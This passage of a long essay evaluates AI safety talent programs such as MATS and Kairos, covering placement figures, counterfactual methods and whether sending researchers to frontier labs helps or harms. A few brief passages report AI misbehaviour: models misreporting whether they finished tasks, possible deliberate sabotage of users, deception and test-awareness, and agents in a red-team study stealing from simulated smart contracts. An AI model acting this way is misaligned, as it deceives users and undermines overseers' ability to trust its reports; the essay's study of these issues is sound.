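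The histories also suggest that student groups most benefit the people who run them. At least four of Bergal's nine helped to start or run one: Wu at Harvard, Catherine Brewer at Oxford, Ryan Kidd at the University of Queensland, and Rachel Weinberg, who later founded The Curve, a conference on AI. Kidd ranks his effective altruism group as the biggest influence on his career, partly because it gave him experience managing projects. But people who volunteer to run a group are already more committed than those who only attend.

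The organizers of the 2022 Harvard and MIT programs have also gone into different kinds of work. Sam Marks, who ran the introductory course, is now at Anthropic. Trevor Levin, who helped organize the retreats, works on AI policy at Coefficient Giving. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, the other retreat organizer, now works on strengthening democracy at Civitech, according to Stanford EA's *Meet the Team*. He earlier helped found the Stanford initiative that incubated MATS. A table of current jobs would place him outside the field, even though he helped bring many people into it.

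### The 80 alumni Kairos found

In 2026, Kairos reviewed the records of all its programs and identified around 80 people who had since taken full-time roles at what it calls core AI safety organizations. An AI agent searched for alumni who now had such roles, and staff then checked by hand that each person had the job and that the employer was "mission-aligned", which Kairos describes as a relatively high bar. Kairos considers the total conservative. That seems right in one respect, since the agent would have missed people with little online presence.

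The main missing figure is the number of people Kairos searched for. Eighty successes would be 10% of 800 alumni but only 4% of 2,000. BlueDot Impact could calculate a rate for its 2022 course because it started with the full list of participants. Kairos must have had a similar list, since the agent needed names to look up.

The 80 are also not a sample of club members. They include alumni of SPAR, which is now far larger than Pathfinder. Pathfinder enrolls organizers, so a student who only attended a reading group would probably not appear in Kairos's records. The 80 are not split by program, so most may have come through SPAR and few may ever have belonged to a university group.

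It is also unclear whether Kairos counts lab safety teams as "core AI safety organizations", since a frontier lab's main business is building AI. When Pathfinder describes where its mentors have worked, its examples of top safety organizations are METR, RAND, MATS, Redwood and the US government's AI safety institute, and include no frontier lab. But Bergal, whose team is Kairos's main funder, lists Anthropic's safety teams alongside Apollo, Redwood and METR as places that do AI safety work, and Kairos may well agree.

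The meaning of the total depends on whether Kairos counted lab safety teams. If it did, an unknown number of the 80 work at labs, and a critic of the labs would want to subtract them. If it didn't, all 80 do independent work, and an unknown number of lab safety researchers should be added. In either case, Kairos searched for people in safety roles, so the results would omit an alumnus on a pretraining team, and the count can't show whether the programs also supply capabilities workers.

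Based on its recent alumni, Kairos now estimates that its most promising participants need five to nine months to start making a difference, down from its earlier estimate of one to three years. Some have left university or well-paid jobs to move faster. The estimate describes a small minority, since "most promising" might mean the top tenth of SPAR participants and the top 30% of Pathfinder's organizers. Moving faster also leaves clubs less time to help people think about which employer to choose.

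### What the groups publish

None of the AI safety groups at Harvard, MIT, Stanford, Berkeley, Oxford and Cambridge appears to publish the share of its alumni who work at frontier labs. The Seeding Initiative calls the Harvard, MIT and Berkeley groups some of the field's strongest talent pipelines, but gives no placement figures for them.

MIT AI Alignment gives the most detail about its alumni. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, METR, Redwood, the AI Futures Project and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as employers of former members, and says others work in policy, government and non-technical jobs. It doesn't say how many went to each. The group also reports more than 300 active members and 43 papers by members and alumni. Harvard's group, HAIST, shows the logos of organizations where members have taken full-time jobs on its home page, also without numbers.

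Stanford's effective altruism group profiles a few selected alumni, though one profile is an unfinished template. Stanford AI Alignment, a separate group, says its mission is to get students into high-impact safety careers faster, which placement data would measure. The Berkeley AI Safety Student Initiative advertises a course and a research program. The Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI) says it supports Oxford's existing safety community and introduces new people to the field. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub lists courses, a mentorship program and paper discussions with guests from DeepMind and elsewhere. These descriptions may help students decide whether to join, but they give funders almost no information about where members end up.

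Two groups outside these six have published numbers that allow a rough estimate of how many participants go into AI safety. The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative placed more than 15 members in AI safety roles in the 2025–26 academic year, which it calls an outlier. Georgia Tech reports that more than 70 students take the group's introductory fellowship each semester. If nobody took it twice, that is about 140 people a year, or roughly one placement for every nine participants. This isn't a true success rate, because many of the 15 probably joined in earlier years and some roles could be temporary. It does suggest that even in a very good year, the large majority of a successful club's participants don't go directly into AI safety. Former members work at Anthropic, RAND, METR, the UK AI Security Institute and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, but the university doesn't say how many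 work at each.

*Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, by Lucy and Josh, describes the group they founded at the University of British Columbia. They report that it ran programs for more than 50 people in its first year, and that they know of about seven former participants who now work in AI safety. That is at most about 14%, though they may have missed some. They don't name the employers, and they acknowledge that they never defined what counts as working on AI safety.

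They also asked participants in their first introductory course whether they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. Twenty-two people answered at the first session and 16 at the last, and the answers barely changed. Some of the small difference could come from uninterested people dropping out. Josh had expected strong arguments about AI risk to change many students' plans, since students often put little thought into their careers, and was surprised by the result.

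Lucy spent the second semester in London on the Pivotal fellowship, and both founders have since handed over the club to work on AI safety directly.

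## How to estimate what a program changed

The founders of the University of British Columbia group know of about seven former participants who work in AI safety, but they can't know how many of them would be doing so if the group had never existed. Every placement figure has this limitation, because a program's counterfactual effect is the difference between where its alumni are now and where they would have been without it, and a placement rate measures only the first.

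When a program is selective, its placement rate can be much higher than the share of participants who got jobs because of it. MATS made offers to about one in 18 applicants for summer 2026. It looks for people who are good at research and want to work on AI safety, and those people are the most likely to get into the field another way. A program that picked 100 people who were about to get safety jobs, and taught them nothing, could report a placement rate of 100%.

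In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited 17 programs, including MATS, SPAR, BlueDot and Anthropic's fellowship. None had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part. Thomas-Walters noted that 30% of MATS alumni said they would have come without a stipend. People that motivated might well have entered the field anyway. But their answer is weaker evidence than it looks. MATS pointed out, about an earlier version of the question, that alumni answer with hindsight and that some could do without a stipend because MATS gave them housing and food.

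### Three questions

To judge what a program changed for an alumnus who now works at a frontier lab, an evaluator needs to ask:

1. Would this person have entered AI safety without the program?
2. Would this person have joined a lab?
3. Would the lab have filled the post with someone else?

A program can change the kind of work someone does or where they do it. Without the program, an engineer who now works on safety at a lab might have taken a capabilities job there, and the lab's headcount would be the same. Another alumnus who now works on safety at a lab might have done so at a nonprofit if they hadn't met a mentor from the lab.

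A simple formula combines the answers for each destination:

effect on headcount = (A − B) × (1 − s) + r

A is the number of alumni who work at the destination, and B is the number of participants who would have worked there without the program. The answer to the third question determines s, the share of the affected posts that similar people would have filled. Those people are displaced hires, and r is the number of them who come to this destination after losing a post elsewhere.

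Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of a program's 100 fellows join labs and 20 of them would have done so anyway. The program sent 10 extra people. If similar people would otherwise have filled half of those 10 posts, the labs gain five employees, not 30. Displacement matters only for the extra 10, since the other 20 would have taken their posts anyway.

The table extends the example to all 100 fellows. It assumes that the 11 displaced people find work outside the field.

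| Destination | Fellows there | Would have been there anyway | Displaced hires | Effect on headcount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | 30 | 20 | 5 | +5 |
| Independent safety work | 40 | 25 | 6 | +9 |
| Further training | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Outside the field | 15 | 40 | 11 arrive | −14 |

This program could advertise that 70% of its alumni work at labs or in independent safety work, even though it added only 14 people to those two groups. The result also depends on where displaced people go. If the five who lost out on lab jobs found new posts at nonprofits, the gain in independent work would be 14 rather than nine.

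An evaluator should repeat the calculation separately for lab safety teams and for other lab jobs, because a program could reduce the number of people who take those other jobs. One fellow in MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort told MATS that, without the program, they would probably have become a research engineer at an AI lab, though they doubted this was realistic. If such a person goes to a nonprofit instead, the lab has one fewer engineer, at least until it hires someone else.

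A and B should also be for the same date. Ryan Kidd, replying to Thomas-Walters, said that MATS mainly aims to get people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, although many of its alumni wouldn't have been hired without it. Ten fellows who each start a year early add ten years of work, which could be very valuable if advanced AI arrives soon, but comparing A and B five years later would show no effect.

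### Who else would have taken the job?

The third question is the hardest because only employers can answer it. Thomas-Walters found that only 80,000 Hours had come close to addressing it, by reporting 15 headhunting placements in which the employer wasn't otherwise considering the person it hired. Those employers might still have found someone else.

Displacement is probably common in junior research jobs. Weronika Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* puts the number of people finishing research fellowships in 2026 at 2,000 to 2,500, and many of those programs accept fewer than 3% of applicants. The employers MATS interviewed lacked senior staff to supervise juniors. If a team can supervise only two juniors, it can hire a third excellent candidate only in place of one of them. But a selective employer may prefer an empty post to a weak hire, and then a well-trained fellow fills a job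 that would otherwise have stayed vacant. Founders don't take anyone's job, although they may take money that a funder would have given to another project.

Labs can probably find substitutes for a program's graduates more easily than nonprofits can, because labs pay more. If so, counting placements exaggerates a program's effect on labs more than its effect on nonprofits. That would weaken both the claim that a program staffs the labs' safety teams and the criticism that it helps labs grow.

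Evaluators could estimate a program's effect on hiring with fairly little effort. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, right after each hire, who else was in the final round and what they would have done if the successful candidate hadn't applied. A manager whose second choice was equally good might still say that the program saved weeks of searching, but that is a different benefit from adding a researcher to the field.

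### What alumni believe

Most evidence on the first two questions comes from participants. In MATS's 2024 survey, 78% of respondents thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. Suppose "possibly" means a 20% chance and "probably" an 80% chance. MATS would then have caused about 16% of the publications if everyone in the 78% had chosen "possibly", and about 62% if everyone had chosen "probably".

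A program can also change what someone publishes without changing their career. The most common type of publication was a post on LessWrong, a discussion forum, and someone who would never have written one without MATS might still have ended up in the same job. Smaller groups told MATS that it had sped up their publication by one to six months (14%) or by more than six months (10%).

Founders make more specific claims. Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of Apollo Research, says that Apollo would not exist without MATS, and he is in a good position to judge. But Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* quotes a list of camp alumni that includes two founders and four employees of Apollo. One Apollo researcher, Lucius Bushnaq, called the camp pivotal to his move into the field. Perhaps Apollo needed both programs, in which case adding up their effects would count Apollo twice.

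The founder of Timaeus, another research organization, gave MATS a more useful answer because it estimated a delay. The founder said that something like Timaeus's research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later. Another alumnus thought they would not have gone into technical research without MATS, and wasn't sure that the change was for the better.

Asking people before they start avoids some of the bias, since they have no reason yet to feel grateful. At the start of the winter 2023–24 program, MATS asked its 63 fellows what they would most likely be doing that winter if MATS didn't exist. Of the fellows, 24% said unmentored alignment research, 13% said mentored alignment research, and 21% said work unrelated to alignment at a technology company. One said the Astra fellowship. If each fellow gave only one answer, as instructed, more than a third expected to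 do alignment research anyway.

These answers give a rough estimate of B for one winter only. Someone who would have spent that winter writing ordinary software might have moved into AI safety the following year. For careers, it would be better to ask fellows where they would expect to be in two years without the program.

### Before and after

Kairos believes its programs were the main cause of a large fraction of the roughly 80 career moves it identified. It bases this on surveys before and after its programs, its focus on newcomers, and the fact that many of the people who made these moves had encountered no other AI safety program.

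Before-and-after surveys can mislead because people also change for other reasons while a program is running. SPAR's applications more than doubled in six months, and Kairos says many people traced their interest to recent events, such as the arrival of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. Someone who took part in SPAR during those months might have become more worried about AI without the program, but a before-and-after survey would count the whole change as the program's effect. If a person had met only Kairos, other programs can be ruled out as the cause, but the news or a friend can't.

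Arb Research tried to account for what participants had done before the camp. It looked up 101 participants in three online camps and found that 21 had first published on AI or AI safety afterwards, not counting work from their camp project. Excluding those with earlier research experience in AI or related fields left eight people who had plausibly changed direction because of the camp. The camp's organizers commissioned the assessment, and Arb's directors are alumni of the camp, though another researcher did the analysis.

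In a separate survey, four of 24 respondents called the camp pivotal. If nobody who ignored the survey would have agreed, the share falls to four of 249. Estimates for this one program ranged from 1.6% to 21%, depending on the method. Arb Research settled on 5% to 10%, at a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. One of the eight was Fabien Roger, who was at Redwood at the time and now works at Anthropic, so the camp's effect on independent research later extended to a lab.

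### Comparing applicants near the admission line

A stronger method, called regression discontinuity design, compares people who barely got into a program with people who barely missed. The two groups should have similar skills and motivation, so if their careers later differ, the program is the likely cause. *Marginal Returns to Public Universities* (2024) applied this method to all 35 public universities in Texas. Students just above the admission line were 12 percentage points more likely to complete a bachelor's degree than those just below it, and eventually earned 8% more.

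MATS has much of the data for a study like this. The table gives the counts for summer 2026 from MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 |
| Passed a first screen by a language model | 1,991 |
| Reached the final stage | 804 |
| Mentors invited them to a test or interview, or ranked them | 519 |
| Mentors ranked them | 189 |
| Received an offer | 126 |

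Between the first screen and the final stage, language models scored each application. For the empirical track, by far the largest, research skills counted for half of the score, technical execution for 35% and soft skills for 15%. Roughly the top 600 advanced. The total of 804 also includes other tracks and some people who advanced without a high enough score, as MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* explains.

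Many applicants fall on each side of the score line, but scoring above it gives them only a chance at a place. In MATS's *B6 — How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?*, mentors ranked about 13% of the lowest-scoring fifth of empirical finalists, and some of those would have ended up on the waitlist. Even if all 13% became fellows, and MATS raised a fellow's chance of a safety job by 30 percentage points, the share of people with safety jobs would differ by only about four points between the groups just above and below the line.

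The final offers had no clear cutoff score. Mentors ranked 30% of people in the third-lowest tenth by score, 2% in the next tenth and 38% in the top tenth. The same analysis lists identical percentages for rankings and offers. This must be an error, because it would mean about 130 offers in one track, and MATS made only 126 in total.

The 63 people on the waitlist are a more promising comparison group. Mentors had ranked them, but MATS didn't offer them places. An evaluator could compare them with the fellows whom the same mentors had ranked lowest. Selection is imprecise enough for the two groups to be similar. MATS found that application information explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort.

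Thomas-Walters proposes checking who works full time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision. Public profiles would show this for most people, so the study wouldn't depend on who answers a survey. An evaluator who also recorded employers and teams could use the comparison to answer the first two questions. For example, if 35% of the fellows and 25% of the waitlisted applicants worked at labs, the program would have raised that share by about ten percentage points.

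### What could go wrong

The main difficulty is the small sample. If 70% of the 126 people with offers and 50% of the 63 on the waitlist later worked in AI safety, the difference would be 20 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 35. If the evaluator used only the 40 people closest to the cutoff on each side, the interval would include zero. The problem is worse for capabilities jobs because they are rarer. Even if MATS doubled the share of people in them from 5% to 10%, an evaluator probably couldn't distinguish the increase from chance with a sample of this size. Combining four cohorts of this size would halve the margins of error.

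Many rejected applicants also try again. According to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, about 26% of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before, and mentors ranked them more than twice as often as newcomers. Others join a different fellowship. If MATS raises the chance of a safety job by 20 points, but 30% of the waitlist gets the same benefit elsewhere, a comparison with the waitlist will show a gain of only 14 points. That is the right number for a funder choosing between MATS and other fellowships, but too low for one deciding whether to fund fellowships at all.

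Displacement has the opposite effect. A fellow may get a job that would otherwise have gone to someone on the waitlist. The comparison would then show a gain for the fellows and a loss for the waitlist, although the field has the same number of people as before.

The method also reveals little about the strongest fellows, who were never close to the admission cutoff. Someone who had worked with ML4Good told Thomas-Walters that the best three participants in a camp often have more impact than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters replied that such people are also the most likely to succeed without the program. Both could be right, and a study of applicants near the cutoff can't determine how much the program helped the strongest participants. Such a study is therefore more useful for deciding whether MATS should admit ten more people than for deciding whether it should exist.

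One critic suggested a lottery among the best applicants, which would cover more than those near the admission cutoff. Kidd objected that mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and that results would take 6 to 18 months when every cohort matters. Thomas-Walters answered that a study of past applicants wouldn't change anyone's admission, though programs would need a legal basis, such as new consent, to use old applications for it. The critic also worried that a program could run the study privately and publish only favorable results. Announcing the definitions and planned analysis in advance would make that harder.

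Kidd says that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but hasn't published the results. Better evidence may therefore exist, but outsiders can't check it. The first public comparison with rejected applicants may come from ML4Good, which told Thomas-Walters that it aims to include one for its next cohort. Its camps are so short and small that it may need several cohorts to detect an effect.

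## Whether supplying people to labs does more harm than good

An evaluator who knew exactly how many people a program had added to frontier labs would still have to decide whether that was good or bad. Some critics share the programs' aims and have recruited for the field themselves. One, commenting on *AI safety undervalues founders* (Kidd, 2025), described helping the nonprofit MIRI with recruiting workshops between 2018 and 2020. The recruiter saw the clearest change in a participant who arrived with little interest in AI safety and decided, over several conversations, to work on it. A few months later, the participant left a job outside machine learning to do capabilities work at OpenAI, and stayed in that work.

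The recruiter still guesses that the workshops did more good than harm. But someone who persuades others to take AI seriously has almost no control over what they do about it, so the effect can be the opposite of the one intended.

### Kidd's defense of MATS

*How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (Kidd, 2023) argued that most MATS participants would have worked in AI anyway. The typical participant was a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates. MATS therefore wasn't bringing many new people into AI, though it could change what participants worked on.

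Kidd also described barriers that kept out people who mainly wanted an AI career. MATS advertised mostly by word of mouth and on job boards and forums for people interested in AI safety. Applicants had to answer difficult questions about safety and know the material from an introductory course. MATS also paid much less than a typical participant could earn as an industry intern, though more than a comparable academic salary.

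Finally, Kidd estimated that an additional typical MATS participant working on safety would offset the harm from five to ten additional typical capabilities researchers. He thought that most capabilities researchers did work that hardly mattered, such as image generation, and that safety had more easy discoveries left. On that estimate, if a cohort produced five capabilities researchers, their harm would at most cancel the good done by one safety researcher. Kidd thought it very unlikely that a cohort would produce even one to five.

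The first two arguments are in tension because MATS does the most good when it redirects someone who was heading for capabilities work, but its barriers favor people who already care about safety and might have found a safety job without it. Stricter selection would reduce the number of alumni who end up in capabilities work, but probably also the number whose careers MATS changes for the better.

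Some of the barriers have since fallen. MATS was already advertising on Twitter and through a popular YouTube channel in 2023, and by January 2026 it was sponsoring The Cognitive Revolution to find applicants. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, told Kidd in 2025 that half of the participants finishing a recent program couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd said this didn't match his experience. He agreed that more mentors now care mainly about how well a fellow carries out research, but he considers that a strength.

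An alumnus of two cohorts took a middle position, reporting that some fellows in the later cohort seemed never to have thought about the dangers of AI, but most were very concerned. The alumnus also polled fellows about Eliezer Yudkowsky's new book on the subject, and a significant minority seemed to have preordered it. This evidence is thin, but whether fellows are concerned matters because a skilled researcher who isn't worried about AI has little reason to turn down a well-paid capabilities job.

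In reply to the MIRI recruiter, Kidd estimated that about 2% of MATS alumni did capabilities work at frontier labs and that 22% worked on safety at for-profit companies. The second figure is the best available clue to how MATS's safety alumni divide between labs and other employers. If 80% of alumni work in safety, as MATS reports, a little over a quarter of those work at for-profit companies. Fewer work at frontier labs, because the companies presumably include small safety firms such as Goodfire. These figures agree with Clay's finding that most fellows who stay in safety work for nonprofits.

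Kidd's estimate of 2% is harder to reconcile with MATS's later ratio of eight alumni in safety to one in capabilities, which implies that 6% to 10% of all alumni do capabilities work. Both figures could be right if most of the alumni in capabilities work at smaller AI companies. Otherwise, Kidd's estimate was too low or MATS defined capabilities work differently for the later ratio.

### The break-even ratio

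Kidd's "five to ten" is a break-even ratio, the number of capabilities workers per safety worker at which a program's good and harm would cancel out. His argument that safety has more easy discoveries left can be made more precise. Suppose that S people work on safety and C people work on capabilities. If a newcomer matters more in a small field than in a large one, it makes sense to measure a program's effect by how much each field grows in proportion to its size:

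good = G × (new safety workers ÷ S)

harm = H × (new capabilities workers ÷ C)

G is the good that comes from a given percentage growth in safety, and H is the harm from the same percentage growth in capabilities. Setting the two equal gives:

break-even ratio = (C ÷ S) × (G ÷ H)

If G and H are equal, the break-even ratio is the size of the capabilities field divided by the size of the safety field.

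A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* used invented numbers to show how a program that adds equally to capabilities and safety can still raise safety's share of researchers. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS adds 500 to each group. Capabilities grows by 5% and safety by 50%, so the ratio falls from 10 to 1 to 7 to 1. To keep the ratio unchanged, MATS would have had to add 5,000 capabilities researchers along with the 500 safety researchers. The commenter considered even the equal split a very pessimistic assumption about MATS.

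The reply that gave the 8 to 1 figure also put the break-even ratio at about 100, though it added that 10 "isn't crazy". Its writer, probably Kidd revising his own estimate, didn't explain the increase. But MATS's record is well within the break-even ratio even on the 2023 estimate, because 8 to 1 means 12.5 capabilities workers for every 100 safety workers.

| Break-even ratio | Capabilities workers that would cancel out 100 safety workers | Compared with MATS's 12.5 |
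|---|---|---|
| 5 (Kidd's lower estimate in 2023) | 500 | 40 times as many |
| 10 (Kidd's higher estimate, and the invented example) | 1,000 | 80 times as many |
| 100 (the 2026 reply) | 10,000 | 800 times as many |

The margin would remain after some large corrections. The 8 to 1 ratio shows where alumni work but doesn't measure MATS's effect on the number of people in each field. Suppose MATS caused all the capabilities jobs but only a tenth of the safety jobs, because the other safety alumni would have entered the field anyway or took posts from equally good candidates. It would then have added 1.25 capabilities workers per safety worker, still only a quarter of the lowest break-even ratio in the table.

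Exceptional people are a bigger problem for the argument, because Kidd's estimates are about typical researchers. With a break-even ratio of 10, one capabilities alumnus would have to achieve as much as 80 typical capabilities researchers to cancel out eight safety alumni. That is a lot, but an alumnus who founded a successful AI company might do it. An exceptional safety researcher could tip the balance the other way.

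The argument also gets weaker as the safety field grows. In the invented example, the break-even ratio falls from 10 to 7 after one round of recruiting. It would fall to 2 if safety grew to 5,000 people while capabilities stayed at 10,000.

A critic who accepts the formula could still reject the assumption that G and H are equal. But to conclude that MATS does harm, with a field ratio of 10 to 1, they would have to believe that 1% growth in capabilities does 80 times as much harm as 1% growth in safety does good. The number of alumni who take capabilities jobs is therefore a weak reason to oppose MATS. A more serious objection is that the safety workers themselves might do harm.

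### If labs need both kinds of worker

When Kairos announced its $50 million grant in September 2026, a reader asked whether its alumni would help AI companies move faster. Someone who runs a university group replied with the neglectedness argument, saying that training one capabilities researcher for every safety researcher would probably still be worthwhile, and that Kairos did much better than that. The reader then asked the organizer to imagine that AI progress at its current speed requires nine capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, and that many people want the capabilities jobs because they pay so well. In that case, the reader asked, would training equal numbers of both speed progress up or slow it down?

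In the simplest version of this model, labs can't replace one kind of worker with the other, so whichever is scarcer sets the pace:

speed = the smaller of (C ÷ 9) and S

With the forum example's 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, C ÷ 9 is about 1,111 and S is 1,000, so the number of safety researchers limits the speed. Adding 500 capabilities researchers changes nothing, since labs already have more than they can use. Adding 500 safety researchers raises the speed by 11%, at which point the number of capabilities researchers becomes the limit. Adding 500 of each improves the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers from 10:1 to 7:1, but it also raises the speed by 17%, which brings powerful AI closer. Most of that increase comes from the safety researchers.

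Real labs aren't this rigid. If a shortage of safety staff were holding up a lab's most valuable product, it could pay more for them or move engineers from other teams. It is more realistic to assume that both kinds of worker contribute to speed, to different degrees. Let p be the safety field's share of that contribution, so that 1% more safety workers speed progress up by p%, and 1% more capabilities workers speed it up by (1 − p)%. H is now the harm from speeding progress up by 1%. The break-even ratio becomes:

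break-even ratio = (C ÷ S) × (G − pH) ÷ ((1 − p) × H)

The table gives the result for a capabilities field ten times the size of the safety field.

| Safety's share of the contribution to speed (p) | H equal to G | H twice G | H five times G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 10% | 10 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| 30% | 10 | 2.9 | Harmful at any ratio |
| 50% | 10 | 0 | Harmful at any ratio |

MATS's ratio of 0.125 capabilities workers per safety worker is below every positive number in the table. But where G is smaller than pH, each safety worker does more harm by speeding up AI than good by making it safer. A program with no capabilities alumni would then still be harmful, and better placement data wouldn't change that. The reader's objection therefore points to a gap in the neglectedness argument, but it succeeds only if safety work speeds up AI a lot and faster progress is very dangerous.

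Nobody in the exchange estimated p, but it has probably not been zero. On The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd discussed reinforcement learning from human feedback, an alignment method that also made chatbots worth paying for. Its success gave companies a reason to build more powerful models. Kidd was undecided on whether the technique had been worth it, since he thought someone else would soon have developed it. He doubted that safety research could avoid such effects without extreme secrecy and enormous resources.

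The share must also differ between jobs. Someone who makes a commercial model more reliable probably speeds up its developer more than someone who writes policy for a government. The reader who raised the objection agreed that Kairos's other programs seemed more clearly good, but didn't know how much of the $50 million would go to them. Among MATS alumni, the objection applies most directly to the 22% who work on safety at companies, although labs can use published research from anywhere.

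### Work that makes today's models manageable

In the discussion of the 8 to 1 ratio, another critic said they would count some MATS alumni who work on alignment as capabilities workers. They distinguished methods that control present models from methods that would still work on systems far more intelligent than people, and thought most of MATS concentrated on the first kind. They argued that these methods let companies release more powerful models. If companies always release systems slightly too powerful for their methods to control, better methods just mean that the eventual failure involves a more powerful system. The critic no longer believed the most extreme version of this argument, but knew people who did.

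If 80% of MATS alumni work in safety and 10% in capabilities, which fits the 8 to 1 ratio, then reclassifying the 22% who work on safety at companies as capabilities workers leaves 58% in safety and 32% in capabilities. That is 0.55 capabilities workers per safety worker, more than four times the original ratio but still far below five. To reach the range of Kidd's 2023 estimate, a critic would have to reclassify at least four of every five safety alumni, including many who work outside companies.

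Kidd and Habryka also discussed start-ups that build reinforcement learning environments and sell them to labs. Habryka expected many young people who founded a company "in AI safety" to end up making vaguely safety-related environments, and guessed that this would make things worse. He gave the hypothetical example of an environment that trains a model to navigate Wikipedia. Its makers might say it improves safety by reducing false statements, but Habryka would consider it ordinary capabilities work.

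Another commenter thought that such environments did more good than harm, partly because they could make dangerous behavior easier to notice. Models in 2025 often wrote insecure code or misreported whether they had finished a task, probably without any hidden purpose, so a model's deliberate sabotage of its users could look like another mistake. If training removed most ordinary mistakes, the remaining ones would be stronger evidence of bad intentions, and companies could investigate every alarm.

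This commenter conceded that better-behaved models would also make AI companies look more careful than they are, and might prevent minor accidents that would have served as warnings. But the commenter believed that ordinary methods, applied well, had a better than 50% chance of producing AI systems more capable than people and trustworthy enough to do the remaining safety research. Someone who put that chance at 5% would have much less reason to want the environments.

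Habryka accepted that a few kinds might help, particularly for monitoring, but expected labs to use most of them as general training data. Kidd answered that he knew of only two such start-ups with roots in AI safety, and about 150 organizations that promote it. Habryka replied that the business had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more such start-ups would appear within two years.

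### The case for lab safety teams

The main reasons to want safety researchers inside labs are access to the most capable models, influence over how labs train them, and research that other people can use. Some kinds of research need access more than others. Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, pointed out that older models such as GPT-2 don't show many of the behaviors that worry people today, including deception and awareness of being tested. Kidd replied that interpretability researchers hardly need the newest models, because the best freely available ones are about as capable as the leading models were a short time earlier. He saw a stronger case for access in research on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers learn more about that each time the strongest models improve.

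Access is therefore a good reason for someone who studies oversight to join a lab, but not for many interpretability researchers. It also matters less for junior people, since even most Anthropic fellows work with open models and public interfaces.

Influence may be a better reason to supply people to labs. An outside researcher can publish a safer training method, but people at the lab decide whether to use it. Kidd argued that safety researchers can reduce the alignment tax, the extra cost or lost performance from making a model safe. The smaller the tax, the more likely a company is to accept it. If one company sells a model that is nearly as capable as the best and much safer, its competitors can no longer say that this is impossible, and governments can require them to match it.

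By Kidd's own account, though, this plan depends on governments. He said that customers currently have no reason to choose anything but the most capable model, that the race between companies is very reckless, and that stopping it is ultimately a job for governments. Without rules, a lab whose safety team made its models safer could still lose customers to a less careful competitor.

Research inside labs can help bring about such rules. Kidd described a paper by MATS researchers and Anthropic's red team, which tests models for dangerous abilities. They gave AI agents simulated copies of real smart contracts, the programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, and the agents found ways to steal $4.6 million. Kidd thinks demonstrations like this persuade policymakers. Labenz recalled that Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, had similarly urged AI safety researchers to make the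 dangers as concrete as possible. But lab staff need their employer's approval to publish such results, and an employer has reasons to withhold the most embarrassing ones.

Employees can also put pressure on their companies together. By July 28, 2026, 1,134 people had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement by employees of frontier AI companies, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. This number suggests that concerned employees are not isolated. The signatures are weaker evidence that staff can change a company's decisions, because Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed, and it takes little courage to sign a statement that one's boss has signed. Stronger evidence would be a case in which staff delayed a profitable model that their bosses wanted to release.

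### The case against joining a lab at all

Some critics think that even safety researchers should stay away. *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, a post about DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, gives these reasons:

- Safety researchers can't keep up, because other engineers keep making the models more complex.
- Methods for inspecting and aligning models also help companies turn them into products.
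- Research on dangerous capabilities can give colleagues ideas for building them.
- Competition shifts a lab's priorities.

The first two arguments would apply almost as well to a researcher at a nonprofit who publishes everything, so they are mainly reasons to doubt the research. The last two are more specific to labs. A colleague at a lab can act on a dangerous idea before anyone outside has heard of it, and someone whose salary and shares depend on the company may find it hard to resist its priorities.

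Habryka thought that working at a lab also distorts what researchers tell the public. He believed safety researchers had been most useful in gathering evidence that alignment is difficult, but that labs had put many of them under pressure to understate the difficulty. He also doubted that applied safety work at labs had achieved much. He considered Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, about as likely to be safe at superhuman levels as anything Anthropic was building. If so, Anthropic's safety research had made no difference to whether superhuman models would be safe, which is what matters most to him. Kidd, by contrast, thought the research had some value, and wanted more people at both companies working on the safety of future, more dangerous models.

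Safety teams could also help labs recruit. *Mikhail Samin's shortform* accuses Anthropic of lobbying against regulation while using its public language to attract people who worry about AI, and compares this to how OpenAI once attracted talent with its nonprofit structure. If Samin is right, a program that sends respected researchers to a lab also makes the lab more attractive to the next group of graduates, some of whom will take capabilities jobs. The size of that effect is unknown, and placement data wouldn't reveal it.

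Not sending people to labs also has drawbacks. In *agrippa's shortform*, an older discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant was very glad that OpenAI and DeepMind employed people who cared about safety, and thought that shunning them would be a huge mistake. Another agreed that insiders seemed useful, but found it hard to imagine what a well-meaning scientist could have done inside the Manhattan Project to reduce the danger of nuclear weapons. If everyone who worried about AI refused to work at labs, the labs would still build it, but with fewer employees who wanted to object or could warn outsiders.

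Neither side has shown what would happen if programs stopped supplying people to labs. If the labs hired other people instead, the main effect might be that independent organizations would have more candidates to choose from.

### Who gets credit or blame for the labs

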